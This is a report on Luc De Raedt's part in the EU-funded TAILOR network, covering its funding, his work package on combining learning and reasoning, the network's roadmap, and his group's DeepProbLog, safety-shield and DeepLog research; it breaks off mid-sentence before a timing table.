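# Luc De Raedt's role in the TAILOR network and European trustworthy-AI efforts

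## The European networks around TAILOR and De Raedt's place in them

Luc De Raedt is a computer scientist at KU Leuven in Belgium who works on AI systems that both learn from data and reason with explicit knowledge. He received his doctorate there in 1991 and held the chair of machine learning at Freiburg in Germany from 1999 to 2006, according to a profile by the Swedish research network ELLIIT (*Luc De Raedt*). He now directs Leuven.AI, the university's AI institute. In 2020 WASP, a large Swedish research programme on AI and autonomous systems, recruited him as a guest professor at Örebro University. In WASP's *Luc De Raedt*, he says that his research began with logic in machine learning, moved on to probabilistic logic, and now aims at neurosymbolic AI, which adds neural networks. He still held the Örebro post in August 2025, when WASP (2025) reported on his keynote at IJCAI, one of the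 main AI conferences.

In September 2020 De Raedt also joined TAILOR, an EU-funded network of research centres, where he oversaw the work on combining different AI paradigms. TAILOR was one of several overlapping bodies that European researchers and the European Commission set up from 2018 onwards. The same people often sat in several of them, so it is easy to overrate the importance of any one post.

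### What the EU means by trustworthy AI

The term comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the Commission had convened, published in 2019. As TAILOR explains on its site, the guidelines define trustworthy AI by three components, which should hold through a system's whole life cycle. The system should be lawful, so that it complies with the laws that apply to it. It should be ethical, so that it respects ethical principles and values. And it should be robust, both technically and socially, because a well-meant system can still do harm. The guidelines then turn these components into seven requirements:

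- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions about the system and step in
- technical robustness and safety, including resistance to attack and a fallback when something goes wrong
- privacy and data governance
- transparency, which covers traceable decisions, explanations, and telling people that they are dealing with a machine
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
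- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability, including audits and redress for people the system has harmed

Some of these apply to the organisation that runs a system as much as to the system itself, and a research network has limited influence over them. TAILOR concentrated on the technical side. In the grant description on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, the applicants argued that trustworthiness still needs a lot of basic research, and that integrating learning, optimisation (searching for the best solution under given constraints) and reasoning is the only way to achieve it. That is a strong claim, and they supported it there with little more than the statement that no single approach would be enough.

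### The ICT-48 call

Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, funded TAILOR through call ICT-48, "Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres". The call paid existing laboratories to work together rather than building a new institute. CLAIRE, an association of AI laboratories, had a large role in the result. Its *Projects & Collaborations* describes the goal as a critical mass of research capacity that could compete internationally. The Commission selected four research networks and a project called VISION to coordinate them.

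| Project | Subject | Partners | CLAIRE members among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Media | AI for the media sector | 30 | no figure |
| ELISE | machine learning | 23 | 12 |
| HumanE AI Net | AI that empowers people and society | 53 | 81 |
| TAILOR | foundations of trustworthy AI | 54 | 88 |
| VISION | coordination of the four networks | 9 | 31 |

The member counts can exceed the partner counts, presumably because one university can have several member labs.

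The four networks and VISION together founded the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA), which gives PhD students access to teaching and expertise across the networks. TAILOR, HumanE AI Net, VISION and CLAIRE also organised Theme Development Workshops, where researchers met companies and other interested parties from one sector to agree on research problems worth pursuing. By early 2022 they had held three, on the public sector, future mobility and healthcare. TAILOR called all three successful in its own report on CORDIS, and it included the workshops' applied research questions in its roadmap.

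### TAILOR's size, dates and instruments

In slides for its first workshop, TAILOR (2020) gave a start date of 1 September 2020, a total budget of €12 million and a consortium of 54 partners in 20 countries. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden coordinated the project. Ten partners came from industry, including Volkswagen, Bosch, Philips and ABB. Split evenly, the budget would give each partner about €220,000 over the whole project, enough to fund some researcher time, travel and meetings but not to run a laboratory. Around 100 other labs joined the network without being partners.

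CLAIRE counts 55 partners in the consortium, and the project's CORDIS factsheet lists a coordinator and 58 participants. Five of those participants are linked third parties, which work on the project for a partner but did not sign the grant agreement. Without them the total is 54, as in the slides and the network's report to the Commission.

TAILOR ended on 31 August 2024, a year later than planned. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *TAILOR* gives that date and marks the project as finished, and the network's own profile, TAILOR's *A Network On the foundations of Trustworthy AI*, also describes a four-year project. Jožef Stefan Institute's *TAILOR*, a project page from a Slovenian partner, still lists the end of the original 36-month plan, 31 August 2023. The pandemic probably explains the extra year, since the partners held no physical project meetings in the first 18 months.

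The project had four instruments. The first was the roadmap, which set out the research challenges. The second was a basic research programme with five strands: trustworthiness, ways of combining the three approaches, systems that choose their own actions and improve with experience, systems that work in social settings, and AutoAI (automating the construction of AI systems). The third was a connectivity fund, which paid for joint projects and long research visits. Labs outside the consortium could apply to it if they had joined the network. The fourth was a set of collaboration activities, such as staff exchanges, training materials and joint supervision of PhD students.

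### CLAIRE and the origins of TAILOR

CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, is two years older than TAILOR. Holger Hoos of Leiden University, Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence launched it on 18 June 2018, with a vision document that 600 researchers and other backers signed. CLAIRE's *About* traces the initiative partly to a letter of intent on AI that 25 European countries signed in April 2018 and the preliminary Commission strategy that followed. The founders also took inspiration from ELLIS, an earlier campaign for a European machine-learning laboratory, but CLAIRE aimed to cover all areas of AI. It emphasised "human-centred" systems and sought to make "AI made in Europe" a brand as well known as CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

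The founders also wanted funding on CERN's scale. An early CLAIRE plan included a central hub with a "Google-scale" computer centre, regional centres of excellence, and at least ten years of funding at roughly ten times the level of a FET Flagship. Flagships were the EU's billion-euro research programmes, so the total would have been about €10 billion. TAILOR had about a thousandth of that budget. It kept the plan's collaborative network but had nothing like the hub.

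TAILOR clearly grew out of CLAIRE. ZHAW's *TAILOR*, a project page from a Swiss university of applied sciences, calls the network "a proud brainchild of the CLAIRE initiative". Heintz belonged to CLAIRE's extended core team. Hoos and Slusallek were among the twelve organisers of TAILOR's first workshop, as was De Raedt, and the programme included a session for CLAIRE. At this stage the CLAIRE association itself contributed through its members; CAIRNE's *Projects & Collaborations* explains that it could not yet join funded projects as a partner.

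CLAIRE is now called CAIRNE. The association says it learned after about five years that "CLAIRE" was a trademark and changed the acronym on its lawyers' advice. The change took effect on 1 October 2024, according to L3S, a German research centre and member. The full legal name stayed the same.

### De Raedt's posts

De Raedt's firmest tie to CLAIRE is a seat on the steering committee of its Brussels office, which CLAIRE established in January 2020 to deal with the Belgian AI community and the EU institutions. He was on the committee by about the end of 2021, when a CLAIRE page listed him alongside an announcement for January 2022. A later page, from March 2023 or after, still listed him. His membership is certain for 2021 to 2023 but unconfirmed after that. Since CLAIRE was renamed CAIRNE, it has described the committee as including experts from KU Leuven, but these may not include De Raedt,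 because his Leuven colleague Bart De Moor also had a seat.

The later Brussels page also lists De Raedt as contact person for a member laboratory, KU Leuven's Lab for Declarative Languages and Artificial Intelligence. This is a modest role in an association with more than 400 member groups, and whether he still holds it is equally uncertain.

His ELLIS fellowship belongs to a different, established network that connects leading machine-learning researchers across Europe. In January 2021, KU Leuven announced that he was taking part in a new ELLIS fellow programme on "Semantic, Symbolic and Interpretable Machine Learning", a subject very close to his own work. His ELLIS profile, *Luc De Raedt*, lists him as a Fellow. The fellowship probably continues, but the profile is undated, so the announcement provides the only firm date.

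None of these is an executive post. Hoos chaired CLAIRE's board and led VISION, Heintz ran TAILOR, and Hans De Canck chaired the Brussels office. But the Brussels office put a statement by De Raedt at the top of its web page, in which he called it an illusion that deep learning would solve all of AI. He wrote that a self-driving car has to reason about traffic regulations as well as learn, and that AI would only fulfil its long-term promise if Europe's researchers and funders fostered every technique. This view is close to the premise of TAILOR. The statement's prominent placement shows that CLAIRE found him a useful advocate, but not that he shaped the ICT-48 call or the Commission's choice of projects.

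### Did the networks reduce fragmentation?

TAILOR justified its grant on the grounds that European research groups were isolated from one another, so joint work is the natural thing to measure. After 18 months it reported more than 100 scientific articles, of which more than 14, or roughly one in seven, had authors from two or more partners. That share looks low for a project meant to bring groups together, although papers take time and the partners could not travel. Figures for the full four years would be a much fairer test.

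The European Court of Auditors (2024), the EU's external auditor, produced the main outside assessment of EU spending in this area. It examined the Commission's AI plans from 2018 on and the EU's funding of AI research from 2014 to 2022. Its overall judgement, as given in the press release, was that the EU had so far had little success in developing Europe's AI ecosystem and that coordination with the member states had only "limited effects".

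The auditors criticised the Commission for relying on the excellence networks alone to coordinate national research agendas, while its AI plans contained no research priorities. The US plans set out detailed priorities after several rounds of consultation. The auditors also objected that private companies neither helped to programme the networks nor co-financed them, whereas American companies had been paying into federal AI research institutes since 2020. They linked this to the networks' lack of specialisation by sector. They overstated this lack of specialisation, since AI4Media served a single sector and 12 of its 30 partners were industrial organisations. TAILOR had industrial partners too, but their participation does not mean that they helped to pay for the network.

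The auditors' sharpest criticism concerns funding. Several Commission departments, agencies and partnerships managed AI money, and no EU body coordinated the projects at any stage. The auditors found that the EU had paid for three separate taxonomies of AI without coordinating them, including one from VISION, the project whose purpose was to coordinate. But 42% of Horizon 2020's AI grants had beneficiaries in at least three member states, against 28% for the programme as a whole, so AI researchers were working across borders more than most. In Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), Robert Praas, an AI specialist at the Brussels think tank CEPS, called the report an "accurate assessment" and suspected that the Commission lacked the staff to match its ambitions.

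All this is mostly evidence about how the EU distributes money. The auditors did not test whether laboratories in TAILOR or ELISE worked together more than they otherwise would have. The ten projects they sampled were finished projects in environment, smart mobility and industrial robotics.

In its reply, the European Commission (2024) agreed to reassess its investment targets, monitor its AI plan regularly and do more to get research results into use. It refused to track AI spending across the whole EU budget or to set AI-specific performance indicators, arguing that the paperwork would burden grant holders and that the technology changes too fast. On coordination, it pointed to Adra, an association that CLAIRE, ELLIS and three other bodies had founded in 2021 as the private side of an EU partnership on AI, data and robotics. The Commission said that Adra and a related project monitored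 everything the partnership funded, but it did not name any of the four excellence networks. The auditors had found that these networks lay outside the joint programming with such partnerships, so it is doubtful that the monitoring covered them.

### After ICT-48

Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, continued to fund networks of excellence, with new consortia and different subjects. One of them, dAIEDGE (Adra, 2025), began in September 2023, a year before TAILOR ended, under coordinator Alain Pagani at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. It works on trustworthy and efficient AI "at the edge", meaning on local devices instead of in distant data centres. Like the ICT-48 networks before it, dAIEDGE is a network of excellence, but it does not continue TAILOR's work on combining learning and reasoning.

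KU Leuven is a partner in dAIEDGE, but that doesn't mean De Raedt has a role in it. The university has many AI groups, and computing on small devices is fairly far from his own research.

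## De Raedt's work package in TAILOR

TAILOR's fourth work package, WP4, dealt with the project's central question of how a single AI system can learn, reason and optimise. Researchers have mostly studied these abilities separately. Deep learning specialists build neural networks that learn from data, logicians build systems that draw conclusions from facts and rules, and optimisation specialists build solvers that search for the best timetable or delivery route. TAILOR combined these approaches because each does well on some tasks and badly on others.

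### Combining representations

WP4 started from the observation that these approaches differ most visibly in how they represent knowledge. A neural network stores it in numerical weights, while a logical system stores it in explicit statements. WP4 therefore aimed to combine the representations and then design learning, reasoning and optimisation methods that work on the combined representations.

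This was a practical choice, and De Raedt's scheme left out two approaches to learning, evolutionary and analogical, which are not tied to particular representations. His 2020 slides, *TAILOR WP 4*, mention both.

Under WP4's standard, two representations were unified only if their combination preserved the properties of both. A neurosymbolic system, for example, should be able to perform logical inference as a purely logical system does and deep learning as a pure neural network does. Existing systems did not meet this standard because they either built the logic into the network or used logical rules only to guide its training, which severely limited their ability to reason and explain.

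In 2020 TAILOR justified WP4 partly on the grounds that deep learning could not really be used for complex reasoning, which is no longer true of the best language models. Its other argument, that symbolic systems are easier to explain and verify, though less flexible, has held up better.

### Why explainability, and why no time or action

WP4 concentrated on explainability, on the grounds that, of all the dimensions of trustworthy AI, it depends most on the choice of representation, and that the other dimensions require it. The first reason is convincing, since people can read a rule such as "patients with this allergy must not receive this drug" but not a million weights. The second is too strong. Explanations help an auditor to look for discrimination or decide who is responsible for an error, but a system can resist attack without explaining anything. TAILOR's own *Strategic Research and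 Innovation Roadmap* warns that privacy is in tension with explainability.

WP4 also aimed to explain a model's results through knowledge of the subject, such as medical concepts, rather than by making the internal computation visible. Yet its plans included extending relevance propagation, a technique much closer to the second approach, which traces a network's output back through its layers to the parts of the input that mattered most.

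WP4 covered only what De Raedt called the static case, with "no time, no action, no dynamics, just like in a database". He gives no reason in his slides, but it is probably that another TAILOR work package, WP5, studied how AI agents decide and learn how to act.

The restriction made the problem more manageable, but it also moved some of the hardest safety questions out of De Raedt's work package. In its roadmap, TAILOR assigned the risk of an autonomous agent getting out of control to WP5, along with human oversight and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification). De Raedt's favourite example, a self-driving car that must reason about traffic rules, needs work from both packages. The two teams held a joint workshop in June 2023, nearly three years into the project.

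### Five communities and four tasks

De Raedt wanted to integrate research communities as well as methods. De Raedt named five, each of which already combined some of the representations:

- deep and probabilistic learning, which joins neural networks with probability and covers much of current machine learning
- neurosymbolic computation, which joins neural networks with logic
- statistical relational AI and probabilistic programming, which join logic with probability
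- research on knowledge graphs and ontologies, which joins logic with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words or objects, so that similar things get similar numbers)
- constraint programming combined with machine learning

These groups had their own specialised workshops, and one aim of WP4 was to bring the groups together. WP4 divided its work into four main tasks that spanned the different groups.

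De Raedt led Task 4.1, on integrated representations for learning and reasoning. It was the most theoretical of the four tasks, and the others could build on it. His group was to work out what combined representations mean, how to train them, and how to make the algorithms fast enough for large problems. It gave special attention to systems that can be trained end to end, like a neural network, and still reason symbolically. It also planned to study how a system can estimate its own uncertainty.

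Michela Milano of the University of Bologna led Task 4.2, on learning and optimisation. Experts usually write an optimisation model's goal and constraints by hand. Milano's task was to learn them from past data instead, and to use machine learning to improve the solvers. One example was a model that schedules jobs in a data centre to save electricity and keeps adapting as it runs. Scheduling involves time, which WP4 excluded, so the package evidently did not apply that restriction strictly.

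Marco Gori of the University of Siena led Task 4.3, on embeddings, knowledge graphs and ontologies. Embeddings work well for simple inferences, but it was unclear how to use them for multi-step reasoning. Bastian Leibe of RWTH Aachen led Task 4.4, on perception and vision. Vision systems could identify what was in a scene very accurately but were poor at interpreting why something was happening. A system might need common sense to tell a real object in an image from a picture of one. Jens Lehmann of Fraunhofer IAIS and Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt led two smaller tasks that connected WP4 to the rest of TAILOR.

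De Raedt's position in the package as a whole is less clear. He presented all of WP4 in his slides, was in charge of the session on paradigms at TAILOR's first workshop in September 2020, and opened and closed a later WP4 workshop that covered every task. These activities fit the role of package leader, and he may well have held it, but the title he is known to have held is leader of Task 4.1.

### What the package did

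TAILOR's log for WP4 contains 21 events between the kick-off meeting on 4 January 2021 and a workshop at NeSy 2023, the neurosymbolic AI conference, in Siena on 3 July 2023. The first three workshops took place between March and July 2021 and dealt with Tasks 4.2, 4.3 and 4.1 in turn. Then the log has nothing for almost eight months. Activity picked up again in March 2022 and was busiest between November 2022 and March 2023, when WP4 held four smaller thematic workshops on these subjects:

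- machine learning for optimisation problems that are only partly specified
- explainable and safe AI
- a crossword challenge called WebCrow
- the combination of neural, causal and symbolic AI

Task 4.2 had three workshops of its own, and Tasks 4.1 and 4.3 had two each. Task 4.4, on vision, had none, although it took part in a joint micro-project in November 2022 on neurosymbolic methods, graph embeddings and language models. The lack of workshops matters because vision was one of the two areas in which WP4 had promised to show that its ideas worked in practice. But a log of meetings is only a rough guide to research, and Leibe's group may have done plenty of work without holding workshops.

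WP4 spent more time on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, than on anything else. The seven meetings of a taskforce from Tasks 4.1 and 4.2 make up a third of the log. On 3 March 2022 WP4 held a workshop for all tasks titled "What are the Next Measurable Challenges in AI?". According to its programme, *Workshop 4*, De Raedt gave the introduction and the closing session on next steps. Joaquin Vanschoren discussed lessons from a new track for datasets and benchmarks at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Marco Lippi presented tables of existing datasets and systems for working groups to discuss, and a panel considered what existing benchmarks fail to measure.

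The taskforce was addressing the lack of a test that demands both learning and reasoning. Without one, nobody can tell whether an integrated system is better than a good neural network. Games and puzzles are natural candidates. A crossword solver, for example, must know a lot about language and make the answers fit together on the grid. In January 2023 Véronique Ventos lectured to WP4 on Nook, an AI system for bridge, a game in which players must reason about cards they cannot see. The log lists no finished benchmark from the taskforce, which was still meeting in May 2023.

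De Raedt also taught at the first TAILOR summer school, a free two-day online event in September 2021. He and colleagues gave a three-hour class called "From StarAI to NeuroSymbolic AI" (StarAI is short for statistical relational AI). It was the longest session in the programme that TAILOR circulated.

WP4 had to submit three reports to the Commission, each in two versions, due at month 18 and month 36. The first report covered the scientific foundations from Tasks 4.1 and 4.2, the second covered the practical applications from Tasks 4.3 and 4.4, and the third covered industry, open challenges and the roadmap. WP4 held a workshop devoted to these reports on 30 May 2022, three months after the first versions were due.

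### How TAILOR wrote its roadmap

WP4's work also contributed to TAILOR's roadmap for trustworthy AI research from 2022 to 2030. CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* lists the roadmap's three objectives as strengthening the European network of research centres, turning the principles of trustworthy AI into technical requirements that industry can adopt, and encouraging collaboration between researchers, companies, governments and others.

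The University of Bologna and Inria, the French national computer science institute, were the main contributors. AI-on-Demand Platform's *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022) lists Milano, who led Task 4.2, and Marc Schoenauer of Inria as the first draft's main authors. They began by sending a questionnaire to an extended editorial board, which included the leaders of the research work packages. The replies were too few to build a roadmap on, so each scientific work package discussed its contribution at a workshop instead. At WP5's workshop in July 2021, described in TAILOR's *Roadmap workshop*, Schoenauer presented the roadmap for half an hour and the participants then split into groups. The authors combined the results with material from the three workshops that TAILOR had held with industry and other outside groups.

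More than 80 people discussed the first draft at a workshop in February 2022. In June TAILOR invited further comments, but only from members of its network. Outside groups would be able to comment on the second version. The roadmap is therefore a fair record of what TAILOR's researchers thought, but much weaker evidence of the views of European AI researchers in general.

### The section on integrating paradigms

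The roadmap section corresponding to WP4 lists no individual authors. De Raedt may have contributed to it, but nothing links specific passages to him. Milano's influence is easier to see, because she was one of the roadmap's main authors and the WP4 section cites her work on empirical model learning, a method that learns part of an optimisation model from data.

The section describes three types of system as promising but poorly understood. The first uses rules and constraints as background knowledge for a neural network. The second links machine learning closely with optimisation solvers. The third uses neurosymbolic methods to build knowledge graphs from text, or to combine language with vision. None of the three is devoted to probability, which is one of the five representations on De Raedt's slides and a constant theme of his research.

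TAILOR listed several open questions. One was how a system should balance its neural and symbolic parts, and which knowledge belongs in which. Another was how a language can express both kinds of knowledge and still allow fast computation. A third was whether AI needs one universal representation or works better with several distinct ones. WP4 had set out to build integrated or "unified" representations, but eighteen months later the network did not know whether full unification was the right goal.

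The roadmap's best practical case for WP4's approach comes from the healthcare workshop, and rests on expert opinion rather than test results. The experts singled out rare diseases, which have too few patients to train a purely data-driven model, but about which researchers have a lot of biological knowledge that a combined system could use. They also expected life scientists to trust a model more if its explanations used established biomedical terms.

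Industrial use faced considerable barriers. Some affect AI of any kind: small companies know little about its potential, good data are scarce, and firms often do not share their data with universities. Others concern the methods themselves. Many did not scale to large problems, no off-the-shelf products existed, and most of the software consisted of academic prototypes that were not robust enough for industry. This lack of robustness is a serious problem for a programme on trustworthy AI, because the EU's definition of trustworthy AI includes robustness.

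WP4's subject is then nearly absent from the roadmap's final recommendations. Of the seven scientific recommendations, three concern autonomous agents, three concern AutoAI, and one calls for formalisms that people can interpret, which overlaps with WP4's subject. The clearest reference to integration is in the innovation recommendations, where TAILOR recommended reusable models of hybrid approaches, with benchmarks to validate them.

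### The late addition of foundation models

TAILOR planned its research before foundation models became prominent. Developers train these very large models, such as GPT-3, on huge amounts of general data and then adapt them to many tasks. The roadmap team added a section on these models because they had spread so quickly since the proposal. The team criticised their bias, energy use and opacity, and worried that Europe depended on American companies for them.

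The team also blamed some of the models' incoherent output on their lack of formal knowledge representation, which it thought left them unable to make even very simple deductions. This diagnosis fitted WP4's programme, but it no longer describes current models, which reason far better without the kind of integration WP4 pursued. The team's point about opacity has held up better and is closest to WP4's focus on explainability.

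### Publications and influence on funding

According to its report on CORDIS, TAILOR had produced more than 100 articles by month 18, more than 50 of them top-tier. Both numbers mainly reflect the strength of the laboratories, which would have published a good deal without TAILOR. The 14 or more joint papers are a better sign of what the network added, though the pandemic probably kept their number down.

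None of these figures measures whether TAILOR integrated learning, reasoning and optimisation. Two deep learning groups in different countries can write a joint paper that contains no logic, and a laboratory like De Raedt's can combine logic, probability and neural networks on its own. The figures also cover all of TAILOR, so WP4's share is unknown.

A later, undated page from the University of Freiburg, one of the partners, gives a total of more than 190 publications but not the number of joint ones. The European Commission's *Networks of Excellence* reports that the first generation of networks produced close to 4,000 high-quality publications. TAILOR's 190 would be about 5% of that, which seems too low for one of four networks, so the two counts probably use different rules or cover different periods.

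The roadmap was also supposed to influence what the European Commission funded. The clearest way it could do this was through a Joint Strategic Research Agenda, which six networks first released in September 2023. AI-on-Demand Platform's *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (2023) presents the agenda as a complement to the networks' separate plans, including TAILOR's. TAILOR and ELISE led the work, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*. The Commission calls the agenda a significant contribution to the research funding roadmap of Adra, the association behind the EU's AI partnership.

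TAILOR had an indirect route to the funders. The Commission's statement concerns the joint agenda, not TAILOR's own roadmap, and does not connect either document to a particular call or grant. The 2024 agenda made trustworthy foundation models a new priority, a subject TAILOR had added late to its roadmap. Heintz had also hoped for influence on the law. In AIhub's *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI* (2022), he argued that the legal specialists who draft AI legislation lack expert knowledge of the technology and that researchers should supply it.

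The roadmap may have stalled. TAILOR had promised a second and final version with clear priorities and timing, which the first lacked. But in December 2024, more than three months after the project ended, AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024) still described the first version as a living document and a starting point.

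## How combining logic, probability and neural networks is meant to earn trust

De Raedt's research gives a more exact idea of what "integration" could mean than TAILOR's plans do. He summarizes it as "NeuroSymbolic AI = Neural + Probabilistic + Logical AI" in the plan for his European Research Council (ERC) project, in CORDIS's *Foundations of neurosymbolic AI for learning and reasoning*. Neural networks turn raw data such as images into concepts. Logic draws conclusions from those concepts, using rules that people can read and correct. Probability connects the two, because a network's output is a matter of degree while a logical statement is either true or false.

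De Raedt also has a recipe for building such systems, which Nerode and Liu (2024) published in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, the proceedings of a logic programming workshop. Developers start from a logic, give it a probabilistic interpretation, then turn neural networks into "neural predicates". These are statements such as "this image shows a 3" whose probabilities come from a network. Because the statements have probabilities, developers can train the whole system in the usual way, by working out how a small change in the network would change the final answer.

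As in WP4, De Raedt's test for any combination is that it should include each original method as a special case. In AIhub's *Interview with Luc De Raedt* (2025), he complained that most combinations fail this test because they make everything neural or everything logical.

Fully combining logic, probability and neural networks is hard, and De Raedt's own systems do not quite manage it. *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2024), a survey he co-wrote, grades 22 systems on whether they capture each method fully or in part. None fully captures all three. DeepProbLog, the best-known system from his group, has full ratings for logic and neural networks but not for probability.

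### Adding two handwritten digits

Two years before TAILOR began, *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) added neural predicates to ProbLog, an older probabilistic logic language from De Raedt's group. In the paper's simplest task, adding two handwritten digits, a neural network reads the images and a one-line rule defines addition.

Suppose the network thinks the first digit is a 1 with probability 0.8 or a 2 with probability 0.2, and the second is a 1 with probability 0.3 or a 2 with probability 0.7. Two readings give a sum of 3, so their probabilities add up:

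P(sum is 3) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

A sum of 2 has probability 0.24 and a sum of 4 has 0.14, so the system answers 3. The explanation is the most likely proof, 1 + 2, which has probability 0.56. For larger problems, DeepProbLog collects the rules and facts relevant to the question, turns them into a logical formula and compiles it into a circuit. It then evaluates the circuit, multiplying at every "and" and adding at every "or".

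The individual digits don't need labels. If a training example gives only the correct sum, 3, training raises the probability of that sum above 0.62. If p is the probability that the first digit is a 1, the probability of the sum is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. Raising p raises this probability, so the network learns that the first image is probably a 1.

The rule also makes learning easier. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), the system learned faster and became more accurate than a plain neural network, which had to learn 100 combinations of digits instead of ten separate digits. The gap was modest with 30,000 training examples, so the advantage presumably matters most when data are scarce.

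The case for trust is that a person can check the rule for addition and the system cannot break it, which holds only if the rule is part of the model. Many neurosymbolic systems instead use rules as a penalty during training. In *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) point out that a penalty doesn't guarantee that the trained system will follow the rules. They compared the two approaches on a task where the system sees a 4×4 grid of digit images and must judge whether it is a valid Sudoku. The average precision was 99.7% with probabilistic rules built in and 52.7% with the same rules as a penalty, which was no better than a neural network without any rules.

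Building in the rules slowed training, which took 54 seconds against 2 for the plain network. The choice of logic also mattered a great deal. One type of fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, scored only 50% even when built in. Derkinderen and colleagues presented these tests as a demonstration of their software, not as conclusive evidence. Still, De Raedt's remark to AIhub that with constraints on learning "you know the constraints are going to be satisfied" is true of only one of the two approaches.

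### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

De Raedt's group has also applied this combination to safety. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield stops the agent from choosing dangerous actions. Traditional shields treat every action as either safe or unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) argued that this is unrealistic because sensors are noisy and safety is a matter of degree. De Raedt was one of the paper's four authors, and it won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI.

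Their shield multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) ÷ P(safe under π)

In a simple example, a car can accelerate or brake, and its policy gives each action a probability of 0.5. The safety figures come from a worked example in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), where the sensor puts the probability of an obstacle ahead at 0.8 and the safety rule says that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and braking is assumed to be always safe. Multiplying each action's policy probability by its probability of being safe gives 0.14 for accelerating and 0.5 for braking. Dividing both by their sum, 0.64, gives new policy probabilities of about 0.22 for accelerating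 and 0.78 for braking. The policy's overall probability of being safe rises from 0.64 to 0.84.

Yang and colleagues proved that the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original. The original policy's safety score is the average of the safety probabilities. The shielded policy's score is the average of the squared probabilities divided by the original score, and this result can never be smaller than the original score. Both scores depend on the shield's own rules and sensor readings, so the guarantee does not hold if those are wrong.

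A policy can also be "at least as safe" and still be unsafe. The car in the example still accelerates about one time in five, although the shield itself calculates a 72% chance of a crash. A traditional shield would forbid the action. Yang and colleagues added a training penalty for unsafe policies to reduce such risks, so their description of the method as "safe-by-construction" is rather generous.

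They tested the method on three simple games: collecting stars without touching fires, a version of Pacman, and car racing, where leaving the track counted as a violation. Each game had an easier and a harder version, and they trained every agent five times. Averaging the scores they give for the six versions produces the following picture, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and violations counted from the start of training:

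| Agent | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| traditional shield, noisy sensors | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| traditional shield that sometimes lets any action through, noisy sensors | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| probabilistic shield, noisy sensors | 0.68 | 0.33 |

Yang and colleagues give the reduction as 51.3% compared with no shield and 24.5% compared with the traditional shield. These figures seem to be percentage points, and the proportional reductions are larger, at about 58% and 41%.

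The results vary widely between games. Most of the advantage over the traditional shield comes from car racing, where violations fell from 0.82 to 0.18 in the easier version. In Pacman they fell only from 0.72 to 0.65, and in the easier star game the traditional shield was already almost perfect. So AIhub's summary that the agent was the safest and most rewarding of all is true on average but not in every game.

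The car-racing experiment also shows what happens when the safety rules are incomplete. The sensors could detect grass, but the rules ignored the car's momentum. Even with perfect sensors, the traditional shield led to more violations than no shield, 0.76 against 0.58. The probabilistic shield did much better, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to its ability to take small risks and learn from them. On that explanation, experience made up for the faulty rules, but a real car can't safely learn by leaving the road.

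The "noisy" sensors were very accurate, scoring above 99% on a validation set of 100 images, although a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of 2 or 3%. It is unclear how well the shield would work with much worse sensors.

Looking further ahead makes the agent safer, but computation time grows quickly. In Pacman, planning for three steps instead of one cut violations from 0.82 to 0.57. Evaluating the circuit took 0.01 seconds for one step, 0.66 for three and 27 for four. Someone also has to write the possible future moves into the rules, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes as potentially cumbersome. Games remain the main testing ground. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Debot, Venturato and colleagues, 2025), a later demonstration from De Raedt's group, used shields in MiniHack, another game environment.

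TAILOR, the Flemish AI programme, the Research Foundation – Flanders and KU Leuven all helped fund the 2023 shields work, and WASP partly funded De Raedt, so the result is only partly TAILOR's. It also doesn't fit neatly into WP4, which left out time and action.

### DeepLog and the cost of inference

De Raedt won an ERC grant in 2023 for DeepLog, a project to find common foundations for neurosymbolic AI. The field has dozens of systems, each with its own language and assumptions, which he calls an "alphabet soup". DeepLog is meant to provide shared building blocks, rather than another system, so that researchers can reconstruct existing systems and compare them fairly.

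The main idea is that most of these systems perform the same calculation. For each possible state of the world, they multiply a logical value by a degree of belief, then combine the results. In the digit example, the logical value is 1 if the two digits add up to 3 and 0 if they don't, the degree of belief is the probability of that pair of digits, and the results are combined by adding them. If fuzzy logic replaces ordinary logic, the same scheme describes a different family of systems.

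Derkinderen and colleagues set out the theory and a first implementation in August 2025. Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues released the code in May 2026 as an extension of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks. In their paper, *DeepLog*, they credit the ERC and the Flemish AI programme, but not TAILOR.

DeepLog is also part of De Raedt's answer to the most common practical objection, that exact probabilistic reasoning is slow. He accepts the objection, and told AIhub that probabilistic inference is hard in itself and "you cannot really avoid that". He hopes for progress from systems built for one kind of problem and from better engineering, since neural networks became popular only after people put a lot of work into running them on graphics processors (GPUs).

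The engineering has clearly helped. These are the average times in milliseconds to add two numbers of one to four handwritten digits each:

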